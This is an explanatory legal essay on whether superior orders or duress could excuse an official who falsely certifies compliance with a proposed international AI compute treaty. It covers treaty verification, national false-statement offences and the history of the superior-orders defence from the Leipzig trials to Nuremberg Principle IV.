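# Superior orders and state compulsion as defences for falsifying treaty compliance

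## What does it mean to sign a treaty attestation on government orders?

Superior orders is the plea that the accused acted because a government or a superior ordered the act. Duress is the plea that the accused acted because someone threatened serious harm to them or to another person. International courts have heard both pleas mostly from soldiers and officials on trial for atrocities. A person who falsely certified, on a government's instructions, that a company or a country was complying with a treaty could raise the same pleas.

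Governments that agree to limit a dangerous technology rely in part on written statements about what each side holds and does. A government that intends to cheat needs people to make false statements. Whether those people can later escape liability by pointing to the order, or to the threat behind it, affects how far other governments can trust their signatures. This now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers have drafted agreements that would cap the computing power used to train new systems.

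### Declarations and the people behind them

Arms control treaties often start with declarations by the member states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each member state had to declare its stockpiles and production sites within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and must report every year on certain industrial chemicals. States without nuclear weapons send the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts of their nuclear material, which inspectors compare with plant records, seals and camera footage.

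The state formally makes such a declaration, but people lower down supply the facts. For example, a chemical plant reports its output to a national authority, which compiles the figures, and an official forwards them to the international body. Several people may have handled a false figure before it reaches an inspector, and only some of them may have known it was false.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named executive or official that a developer or a state complies with an agreement, which ties the claim to one person. A well-known model in company law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its periodic financial reports. Companies could already face penalties for false accounts, but the certificate made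 it harder for an executive to claim that subordinates had prepared the figures and no senior executive had read them.

A treaty attestation would place the risk of punishment for a false statement on the signer alone. Sanctions against a cheating government, by contrast, spread the harm across a whole population, and other states often hesitate to impose them. The personal risk gives the signer a reason to check the facts before signing and to refuse if they show a violation. The government would then have to find someone willing to lie, or force someone to. The signature also records who vouched for what.

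The signature adds value only if pleas of orders and duress fail at least some of the time. If an order were a complete defence, a government could remove that value by issuing one. But a signer who knows that no threat, however grave, will ever excuse a false attestation has good reason to keep up the lie after signing.

### AI agreements in late 2026

No AI treaty in force requires personal attestations. The document that looks most like one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI), which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor what those models can do and whether they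 behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found that it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

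Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the others who signed the accord made a promise about how their companies will behave, not an attestation. An attestation is a statement of fact that is true or false on the day of signing, and none of the four layers requires an executive to make one.

Governments have even less in place between them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In late November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither agreement includes a compliance statement for anyone to sign.

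### What the published proposals provide

For treaty language, we have to rely on researchers' drafts. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, exceeded it about fourfold by the paper's figures. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

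An earlier version of the same text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would require each state to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The state would also have to report each run in the monitored band before the run began, with the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. A state that discovered a run above the ceiling would have to report and halt it. The company or agency operating a cluster could also have to declare what its chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun the declared work to check whether the description was accurate. These duties fall on states and operators, and no article calls for a named person's signature.

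Both versions protect people who expose a false declaration. They list "falsification of declarations" among the violations that a whistleblower may report, and they require states to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, threats, criminal proceedings and imprisonment. Both also provide for asylum.

*A Tentative Draft* obliges each state to punish people who carry out restricted research, but it sets no similar penalty for a person who makes a false declaration. The remedies for other breaches all fall on the state: extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, "protective actions" that can include military strikes on AI facilities. A footnote in both versions suggests that governments might explore widening the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence. It does not suggest covering someone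 who lies about another person's training run.

A signer who later confessed might qualify for protection as a whistleblower, since the definition covers employees and public officials and does not exclude people who took part in the violation. It is unclear whether prosecuting the signer for the original lie would then count as forbidden retaliation.

Specialists in verification put little weight on declarations alone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed that the likely cheats would be well-resourced states, and judged that a developer's own report of its test results gives very little confidence by itself. Technical checks could do better, but many are not ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today,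 but probably could after five years of serious effort.

That leaves people as the most readily available method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that declared computing matched its declaration and checking that no undeclared computing took place. It describes six layers of verification, three that depend on hardware and three that depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

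Of these proposals, Baker and colleagues' treatment of false declarations comes closest to the signer's situation. They list possible informants. Engineers who worked on a run could notice that the declaration misdescribed it. Specialists who had to fool the monitoring equipment would know it was false, and so would the officials and executives, in government and in colluding companies, who discussed, ordered or coordinated the violation. Because a government might watch its staff and block their messages, Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send employees to a building that the verifying side controls. There an employee could read the part of a declaration that concerned their own work and report whether it matched what they knew.

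A government that confines knowledge of a violation to a few loyal people may defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and automation may further reduce the number of people who know. An attestation would partly address this problem, because at least one person would have had to vouch for the facts in advance, but it would also give the government an obvious person to pressure.

### A compliance officer and a ministry

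Suppose a treaty of this kind is in force and also requires each large developer to file an attestation. A ministry tells the compliance officer at an AI developer to certify that no training run exceeded the treaty's compute limit. The officer knows that one did but signs anyway. Much will depend on what the ministry threatened, if anything, and on which country's prosecutors bring a case.

### Responsibility, guilt and immunity

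Arguments about "just following orders" tend to run together several legal questions that have separate answers.

A false declaration can put the state itself in breach of the treaty, whatever happens to the signer. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A ministry's conduct counts as the state's own, and so does the conduct of a private person who acts on the state's instructions, which would probably cover the officer's signature. A state in breach must stop the breach and make reparation, but state responsibility does not itself lead to anyone's imprisonment. It also does not replace the individual's responsibility, since Article 58 expressly leaves open any question of individual responsibility under international law.

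A person can be criminally liable only for an offence that some law already defines. Most treaties bind only states, so an offence covering false attestation would more likely come from national law. The prosecution must prove the act and the state of mind that the offence requires, commonly that the signer knew the statement was false. If colleagues had deceived the officer about the training run, the officer would usually not need to plead superior orders, because the prosecution's case would already fail.

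Even if the prosecution proves the act and the knowledge, the accused may still offer a defence, which is a reason for acquittal. Superior orders and duress are separate defences, though the same facts can support both. If the ministry instructs an officer to sign but makes no threat, the officer can plead only superior orders. If it also threatens to jail the officer's brother, the officer may be able to plead duress as well. "State compulsion" loosely describes either situation and is not a single defence.

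Mitigation helps the accused much less than acquittal, because the court reduces the punishment but the conviction stands. The officer is left with a criminal record and probably loses their career. A judge may decide that the ministry's order did not excuse the officer and still think it unfair to sentence them like someone who lied for money. The advantage for the treaty is that the signature keeps its legal force even when the court is lenient with the signer.

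Courts consider functional immunity before any defence. It bars the courts of one country from trying a person for what they did as an official of another, so where it applies, the court never considers whether orders or threats excuse the conduct. The immunity belongs to the state, which can waive it, and it gives no protection in that state's own courts. It also does not establish innocence. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, which concerned a serving foreign minister, the International Court of Justice treated immunity as a matter of procedure and criminal responsibility as a matter of substance. The ministry official who gave the order has a stronger claim to immunity than the compliance officer, who works for a company.

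### Justification and excuse

A defence can be a justification or an excuse. A person who offers a justification claims that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, such as breaking down a neighbour's door to reach a child in a fire. A person who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame for it, as a driver might if robbers forced him at gunpoint to take them to a bank.

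Whether the officer was justified or excused in signing affects everyone else involved. If the officer was justified, then colleagues who knowingly helped to prepare the certificate for the same reason did nothing wrong either. An excuse is personal, so it would cover the officer who was under threat, but a colleague who joined in for a bonus would remain liable, as would the official who made the threat.

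The defences also differ in whether they justify the act or excuse it. To justify signing as the lesser evil, the officer would have to show that a false assurance to every other party did less harm than the ministry would otherwise have done, which is hard to argue when the treaty's drafters fear human extinction. Duress is, on most accounts, an excuse. The officer can concede that signing was wrong and argue that a person of ordinary courage would have signed too. Superior orders is harder to classify. It looks like a justification if a subordinate has a duty to obey and the order makes the act lawful, but it is an excuse if the officer merely believed, honestly but wrongly, that the ministry had the power to give the order.

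## Is a false compliance attestation a crime, and under whose law?

A compliance officer who signs the ministry's false statement almost certainly commits no crime under current international law. Signing it is probably a crime under national law, but the offence and the penalty depend on the country, and the newest AI laws mostly fine the company and do not punish the signer.

### The crimes that international law punishes directly

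The best-known rules on superior orders apply to only a few categories of crime. In 1950 the International Law Commission condensed the law of the Nuremberg trial into seven principles. Under Principle IV, a person who followed an order remains responsible "under international law" if a moral choice was in fact possible. Principle VI lists the crimes concerned: crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

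The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar limit. Its rule on superior orders, Article 33, applies only to crimes within the court's jurisdiction, and Article 5 limits those to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A false statement about a training run is none of these. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement or torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes require an armed conflict, and aggression requires a state to use armed force. Article 22 forbids judges from extending a crime's definition by analogy, so they could not convict the officer of a crime against humanity on the ground that the hidden model endangered everyone.

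The Nuremberg list of crimes against peace includes waging a war "in violation of international treaties, agreements or assurances". The crime is waging the war, so a government that only breaks a treaty has not committed it.

The ICC can punish people for lying to the court itself. Article 70 of the Rome Statute covers false testimony and evidence that a party knows to be false, with up to five years in prison, but it does not cover a false declaration to an arms inspector. In 2016 the judges used the same article to convict Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and four associates of corruptly influencing witnesses in his war crimes trial.

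### When the lie helps someone commit a listed crime

Suppose the ministry hid the training run because it wanted the model to plan an invasion, and the attestation kept the neighbouring state from preparing. The invasion might well amount to aggression, but the ICC could not convict the compliance officer of it, because Article 25 limits liability for aggression to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. That would rule out most junior officials too, though perhaps not the minister.

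The other three crimes have no such limit, and suppliers have gone to prison as accomplices. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government a raw material for mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes, and the sentence rose to 16 and a half years after appeals. The judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of his customers' genocidal intent. *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, considers whether companies that provide AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute.

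An attestation is further from the harm than mustard-gas ingredients or targeting software, and the signer's state of mind would be difficult to prove. The Statute's ordinary rule on assistance requires the accomplice to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A person who signs because the ministry has threatened a relative has a different purpose, so the charge might fail even without a duress defence. Prosecutors could instead use the rule on contributing to a group's crime, under which knowing what the group intended is enough. But an officer who knew only that a run had exceeded a compute limit would not know of any planned atrocity.

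A signer who knew what the hidden system was for could therefore be prosecuted for complicity, but the charge is of very little use to prosecutors in the ordinary case of a concealed training run.

### Creating a new international crime

Governments could instead add a crime to the list. The draft treaty's footnote on crimes against humanity, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, covers only researchers who try to build superintelligence. To cover the compliance officer as well, drafters would have to add a separate offence of concealing such work or rely on complicity in the new crime.

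The argument for making false attestation an international crime is that if superintelligence could kill everyone, hiding its development is at least as dangerous as many acts that are already international crimes. The main objection is that most false attestations would be far less serious. A signer might conceal a training run that slightly exceeded the limit and produced a harmless model. National laws also usually treat false statements as mid-level offences. A new crime would probably need a high threshold, such as knowledge that the concealed work posed a catastrophic risk, which many signers would not meet.

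Adding a new crime to the Rome Statute would also be difficult in practice. Under Article 121, the amendment would bind only the member states that accept it, and the ICC could not try nationals of a member that had not accepted it. The United States and China, which would lead the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, have never joined the court. The process is also slow. Members agreed on a definition of aggression in 2010, but the court could not apply it until July 2018.

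If governments made false attestation an international crime, Principle IV would apply to it directly, and so would Article 33 if the crime were added to the Rome Statute. Without such a crime, those rules influence how lawyers think about the officer's plea but do not govern it.

The main text of *Article IX* relies on national penalties for restricted research, and each state would have to pass or amend laws where necessary to impose them. Drafters could extend the same duty to false attestations by adding a sentence or two.

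### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches individuals

Arms control treaties already require states to create offences in their national law. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state must prohibit people and companies on its territory, including by criminal law, from doing anything the Convention prohibits to states. It must extend those criminal laws to its own nationals abroad, cooperate with other members, and tell the organisation that administers the treaty what measures it has taken. The resulting offence belongs to national law even though a treaty required it, so a British prosecutor, for example, charges a person under a British statute.

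Article VII is less definite about false declarations than about weapons. It requires states to criminalise activities that the Convention forbids, such as producing or stockpiling chemical weapons, or assisting anyone who does. For the accuracy of declarations, it sets a looser duty to adopt "the necessary measures" to carry out the treaty. A state could arguably comply by punishing nerve agent production with a life sentence and a false declaration with a modest fine. A lie that knowingly concealed a weapons plant might count as assistance, but a treaty that depends on attestations should explicitly require states to punish false ones.

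States can take years to carry out even a clear duty. In 2003, six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, many of its members had still not passed the required laws, so they adopted an action plan. In their commentary on chip production, Scher and colleagues cite the Convention as a precedent for controls on chemical ingredients. An AI treaty could also borrow the Convention's duty to pass criminal laws, preferably with a deadline.

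### Offences that already cover false statements

Under the UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the government can serve a notice on a person demanding information it needs for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and anyone who knowingly gives a false or misleading answer faces up to two years in prison. The maximum sentence for producing a chemical weapon under the same Act is life. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 has a similar offence for information that the UK must give the International Atomic Energy Agency.

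Section 5 of the Perjury Act 1911 might cover a false AI attestation in England and Wales without any new offence, if Parliament made the attestation a legal requirement. The section applies to a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a certificate, report or other document that an Act of Parliament requires or authorises them to make or attest. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

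US federal law is harsher and covers more forms of statement. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction normally faces up to five years in prison, even if the statement was not made under oath. An attestation filed with the Department of Commerce would almost certainly be covered, but one sent only to an international inspectorate might not be.

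Congress wrote section 1001 to stop people from deceiving the US government, so it fits poorly when the government ordered the lie. If a federal agency told the officer to sign, the agency knew the truth, and the people deceived were the treaty's other parties. Prosecutors do not always have to prove that a lie fooled anyone. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a union official who had lied to federal investigators, although they already had records that proved him wrong. But those investigators had not asked him to lie. An offence designed to protect a treaty should expressly cover statements to the treaty body and to other governments, so that a conviction does not depend on whether the signer deceived the agency that gave the order.

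The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has the penalties best suited to a signer, because they apply to the executive who signed, whatever happens to the company. An executive who certifies a financial report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

### What the new AI laws punish

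US states have begun to regulate what AI developers say about safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) covers the oversight laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for the most powerful models.

California's law, SB 53, forbids developers of these models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It also forbids large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to make such statements about whether they comply with their own published safety frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The penalty is civil, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it, and only against large developers. Amendments added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according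 to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

New York's RAISE Act also puts the penalty on the developer. New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill to amend the Act, restates the current maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would also require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. Among other things, the verifier would report whether the developer's statements to government bodies about risk and compliance conflicted with the verifier's findings.

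The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in the report it must publish with each new model. The developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. Large developers would also have to register with the government and would owe $10,000 a day for false information in a registration.

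The July text requires signatures from named people, but they work for outside assessors. A lead auditor would certify the results of each large developer's yearly compliance audit. For the very largest developers, a partner at a licensed verification organisation would also certify that the organisation's assessment was accurate and left out nothing material. The bill forbids these organisations from knowingly misrepresenting anything material and lets the government revoke their licences, but it sets no fine or prison term for a partner who signs a false certificate.

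The bill allows prison sentences, of up to 10 years, only for people who wilfully violate an emergency order that suspends or restricts a dangerous model, or who wilfully direct, induce or procure a violation. A signer who falsely certified that a suspended model was off, so that it could keep running, might be guilty of that offence, as might the superior who told them to sign.

The July text, which has since changed, would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that a November version from Representative Lori Trahan would let more protective state laws stand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two competing proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, and points out that none of the three would override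 stronger state laws.

SB 53 and the July bill might not cover the compliance officer's lie even if they did punish individuals. Both apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. A company could therefore train a model far above the treaty's ceiling without coming under either. SB 53 concerns statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework, and the list of subjects for the federal model report does not include training compute.

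SB 53 also makes exceptions for the federal government. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. An agency that wanted a developer to misdescribe a secret project might be able to require this by contract, without threatening anyone.

Individuals are still subject to general criminal law. Section 1001 could apply to a false report to the Department of Commerce. New York makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement, and the crime becomes a felony with up to four years in prison if the filer intended to defraud the state. An officer would plead orders or duress against charges like these.

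### Four courts that might hear the case

The officer's own country has the clearest right to prosecute, because the signing took place there, but it also has the least reason to. The government that ordered the false attestation may control the prosecutors, and a public trial would expose the treaty violation. Some countries have prosecutors independent enough to act anyway, especially if the ministry concealed the order from the rest of the government. In others, the officer may have more to fear at home from refusing to sign, or from telling an inspector the truth, than from signing falsely.

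A foreign state that received the false attestation has a stronger motive to prosecute, but it needs a legal basis for trying someone who lied abroad. International law allows states to prosecute some conduct abroad that threatens their essential interests or government functions. In 1968 a US appeals court relied on this principle to uphold the conviction of Jean Pizzarusso, a Canadian who had lied on a visa application at the US consulate in Montreal. A state could claim jurisdiction on similar grounds over a false attestation addressed to it, but the claim would be weaker if the officer had sent the document only to an international body.

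The foreign state must also gain custody of the officer. Many countries refuse to extradite their own nationals, so the risk arises mainly when the officer travels. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. In 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the alleged conduct was not a crime in Canada because Canada had no equivalent sanctions on Iran. A Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that it could still be fraud there, though Meng went home in 2021 after a deal with US prosecutors. The signer of a false treaty attestation could probably avoid extradition if the country of arrest had no comparable law covering it, which is a good reason for a treaty to require every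 member to adopt the same offence.

A successor government may have custody of the officer and want to expose what its predecessor did, but human rights law forbids a court to convict someone of an act that was not a crime when they committed it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes an exception for acts that were criminal under the general principles of law recognised by the community of nations. Courts can rely on that exception for atrocities, but it is much less likely to cover a false compute declaration. If the old government never made false attestation an offence, the new one could prosecute only under whatever general laws on fraud or false documents existed at the time. After reunification, German courts tried East German border guards under the East German law in force when they fired, unless West German law was milder.

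Finally, the treaty could create its own tribunal. None exists for AI, but states still set up criminal courts by agreement. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed an agreement to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression. A tribunal for attestations could try people whose own governments had ordered the lie, and its founders could define the offence without stretching older laws. It would still need governments to arrest suspects and hand over evidence, and the government that had cheated would be the least likely to help.

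### Whose defences apply

A criminal court normally applies the law of its own country, including that country's defences, even to something the accused did abroad. The officer cannot rely on a defence from home country law in a foreign trial, although the judge may consider that law when deciding whether the officer honestly believed that the ministry could authorise the statement.

The same facts can therefore produce different results. If the ministry had threatened to kill the officer's brother, an English court could acquit the officer, because duress is a complete defence to most crimes in England. Under Article 28 of China's Criminal Law, a court must reduce or waive the punishment of a person who was coerced into taking part in a crime, but the conviction can stand. An international tribunal would look first to its founding treaty. The Rome Statute has articles on superior orders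 and duress, and the founders of an AI tribunal would have to decide whether to copy them.

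## How did obeying orders stop being a complete defence?

In the early twentieth century, one of the leading textbooks of international law treated an order as a complete defence to a war crime. By 1945 the Allies had decided that an order could at most reduce the sentence. Principle IV, the version of the rule that lawyers now quote most often, falls somewhere between these two positions, and its drafters disagreed about where.

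### When only the superior answered

Under the older doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"), a commander who ordered a violation of the laws of war was responsible for it, and the soldier who carried it out was not. According to Takemura's *The History of the Defence of Superior Orders* (2015), Lassa Oppenheim, one of the most prominent international lawyers of the time, advocated this doctrine in the first edition of his treatise. Oppenheim also helped write the chapter on land warfare in the British army's 1914 legal manual, which took the same view. The US Army's rules likewise shielded soldiers who committed war crimes on orders, though an enemy could punish their commanders if it captured them.

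Obeying orders made sense as a complete defence while lawyers regarded international law as binding only on states. The state answered for the act, so it mattered little which of its soldiers had carried it out. There was also a practical argument for the defence. An army cannot easily function if soldiers must judge the legality of every order, and a soldier who refuses one may face a court martial.

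Some courts and legislators rejected obedience to orders as a complete defence before the twentieth century. In 1474 judges at Breisach, on the upper Rhine, convicted the town's governor, Peter von Hagenbach, of murder, arson and rape, although he pleaded that he had obeyed his superior. Germany's Military Penal Code of 1872 generally held only the superior responsible for a crime committed on orders, but the subordinate was liable as an accomplice if he went beyond the order or knew that its purpose was criminal.

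### Two hospital ships

The Treaty of Versailles provided for war crimes trials after the First World War but included no rule on superior orders. The Allies first planned to try as many as 900 Germans in their own courts. After Germany resisted, the Allies agreed to let its supreme court in Leipzig try suspects from a list of 45, according to 1914-1918-online's *Leipzig War Crimes Trials* (2016). Two of the trials concerned submarine attacks on hospital ships.

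Karl Neumann torpedoed the hospital ship *Dover Castle* in the Mediterranean in May 1917. The German Admiralty had told submarine commanders not to spare hospital ships because it claimed Britain was using them to carry troops and munitions. On June 4, 1921, the court acquitted Neumann because he was bound to obey. A hospital ship carrying troops or munitions would have lost its legal protection, and a submarine commander had no obvious way to check the Admiralty's claim.

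Under the older doctrine, responsibility should then have passed to the admirals. A British member of parliament asked that month whether the Allies would add to their lists the people who gave such orders, and Hansard (1921) records the Attorney General's reply that the Allies kept all their rights under the treaty. None of the admirals was tried at Leipzig, so nobody was held responsible for the order.

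The court decided the second case six weeks later. Helmut Patzig, another submarine commander, sank the *Llandovery Castle* in June 1918. He suspected the ship of carrying out military tasks, but Quimbee's *In re Dithmar & Boldt* notes that the attack was against Admiralty policy. He then ordered his crew to fire on the survivors in the lifeboats. Patzig disappeared after the war, and two of his lieutenants, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, stood trial without him.

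Dithmar and Boldt also pleaded their commander's order, but the court convicted them. The judges accepted that subordinates need not question orders and can usually assume they are lawful, except when an order is "universally known to everybody, including the accused" to be against the law. Dithmar and Boldt were professional naval officers, and killing defenceless people in lifeboats was illegal regardless of any theory about the misuse of hospital ships.

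The judges applied the same test in June and July. In both cases they asked what the subordinate knew, as the German code required, and Neumann could believe his order was legal while the lieutenants could not. Lawyers now call this the conditional liability approach, under which an order can be a defence if the subordinate did not know it was illegal and its illegality was not obvious. An order is manifestly unlawful if any ordinary person receiving it would see that it was illegal.

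The convictions influenced later law, although neither man served his full sentence. The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921) reported that the court sentenced each to four years for helping to commit manslaughter, after finding that they had fired "on the impulse of the moment". They escaped within weeks, and in 1928 the court rescinded its decision and acquitted them. French critics called the trials a farce, and during the Second World War the Allies decided not to leave German suspects to German courts again.

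### Article 8 and the test of moral choice

Opinion had turned against treating superior orders as a complete defence before Britain and the United States put German leaders on trial in 1945. Hersch Lauterpacht, who edited Oppenheim's treatise after Oppenheim's death, reversed its position on orders in the 1940 edition. Britain and the United States removed the complete defence from their military rules in 1944.

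Article 8 of the Charter of the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg went further than the Leipzig trials had. It provided that a defendant's obedience to his government or a superior "shall not free him from responsibility", though the judges could consider the order in mitigation if justice required. Under this absolute liability approach, an order is never in itself a defence to an international crime. The rule as written applies whether or not the defendant knew that the order was illegal.

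The Allies had an obvious reason to draft it this way, since most of the defendants claimed to have acted on Hitler's orders and Hitler was dead. If only the superior were responsible, the court could not have punished those defendants.

In their judgment of October 1946, the judges applied Article 8 and rejected the plea. They said that the article matched the law of all nations, which overstated how settled the rule was, since Britain and the United States had only recently adopted it. They also wrote, though Article 8 did not say so, that the true test was "not the existence of the order, but whether moral choice was in fact possible".

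The judges did not explain what should happen to someone who had no such choice, and they did not need to on the facts before them. The defendants included ministers and senior commanders. The judges refused to treat orders even as a reason to give General Alfred Jodl a lighter sentence.

### The argument over Principle IV

In 1947 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Law Commission to formulate the principles recognised in the Nuremberg Charter and judgment. Jean Spiropoulos of Greece prepared a draft that followed Article 8 of the Charter, ruling out superior orders as a defence but allowing them as mitigation.

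The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 46th meeting* (1950) shows that members quickly divided. Jesús María Yepes of Colombia said he would vote against the draft. He argued that an official who received a formal order faced a *force majeure* (an irresistible force), and that nobody could be guilty without freedom to choose. He would have held senior figures in government responsible, but not a soldier who risked death by refusing.

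Georges Scelle of France, the chairman, wanted courts to be able to acquit defendants who had obeyed orders, as well as reduce their sentences. He pointed to the case then before a French military court over Oradour, where German troops had shut villagers in the church and set it on fire. Lawyers disagreed about whether soldiers who had to choose between obeying and being killed could be guilty. Roberto Córdova of Mexico took the strictest position. He compared an officer who orders torture to a gangster who forces one of his men to commit a crime, and said that a man must act rightly even if he would be killed for it.

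James Brierly of Britain suggested that the International Law Commission could add the Nuremberg judgment's words about moral choice to the rule. The next day, the Commission debated whether this would clarify the Nuremberg rule or change it (*Summary record of the 47th meeting*, 1950).

Spiropoulos thought it would be a mistake. He had once read the sentence as Brierly did, but other passages in the judgment had persuaded him that the judges never meant orders to be a complete defence. He thought moral choice affected only the severity of the punishment. Manley Hudson of the United States answered that the judges' words concerned whether the accused had a defence at all, and that they softened the Charter. J. P. A. François of the Netherlands accused Brierly of hiding the disagreement behind a formula that settled nothing.

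Ricardo Alfaro of Panama supported Brierly's wording but worried that in a dictatorship, where orders pass down from the dictator to the lowest official, everyone except the dictator could plead superior orders. He argued that people could still refuse, and gave the example of Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who burned Hitler's order to kill captured commandos. Rommel's rank and fame made him poor evidence of whether the clerks and conscripts Yepes had in mind could refuse.

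Brierly's amendment passed by nine votes to three, and the principle as a whole by eight to two, with two abstentions. Members later removed the sentence on mitigation because they thought punishment was a matter for the court. Under the final text, a person who acted "pursuant to order of his Government or of a superior" remains responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

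The International Law Commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* presents the rule on orders as Article 8 "as interpreted in the judgment". But when the members discussed the rule again privately in July, Scelle summed up that they unanimously agreed they had modified the Nuremberg principles, according to the Commission's *Summary record of the 76th meeting* (1950).

The General Assembly neither formally adopted nor rejected the Commission's text. Cassese, in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, doubts that all the principles were established law in 1950 but notes that lawyers now widely accept them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A treaty can override customary rules, as the Rome Statute later did by allowing a narrow defence of superior orders for war crimes.

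### What the wording left open

Suppose an officer tells a soldier to shoot a prisoner or be shot. On a strict reading of Article 8, a court could convict the soldier and reduce the sentence. Under Principle IV, the soldier could argue that no moral choice was possible and ask for an acquittal. Córdova objected to the amendment because it now seemed that obedience to an order could be a complete defence.

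Separating the order from the threat removes most of the conflict. Article 8 covers the effect of an order and does not mention coercion, so a court can hold that the order never excuses the soldier but that the threat to shoot him might, under the law of duress. Takemura describes a similar view among some international lawyers, who do not accept an order as a defence in itself but consider it when assessing duress or a genuine mistake. The founders of later tribunals, including those for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, copied Article 8 almost word for word and left out the moral-choice proviso. The Yugoslavia tribunal later treated duress as a separate question.

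Orders are harder to separate from compulsion in a dictatorship, where an order may carry an unspoken threat. The test in Principle IV is whether a choice was possible "in fact", so a court has to examine the danger that the particular person faced. A law requiring obedience would not be enough by itself to show that the person had no choice. But the principle does not specify how serious the danger must be, or whether a threat to someone else counts.

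It also does not address a subordinate who honestly believed the order was lawful, as Neumann apparently did. Hudson reminded the Commission of a Red Cross proposal that would have removed the defence only if the accused had reasonable grounds to know the act was a breach. Governments had left that proposal out of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and the Commission did not revive it.

### The Einsatzgruppen judgment

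Two years before the Commission voted, a US court at Nuremberg had interpreted the moral-choice test in detail when it tried leaders of the Einsatzgruppen. These mobile SS units followed the German army into the Soviet Union and shot Jews and other civilians. The prosecution estimated that they killed one million people. Judges in other postwar trials applied the test to industrialists, but the Einsatzgruppen leaders had supervised killings in person.

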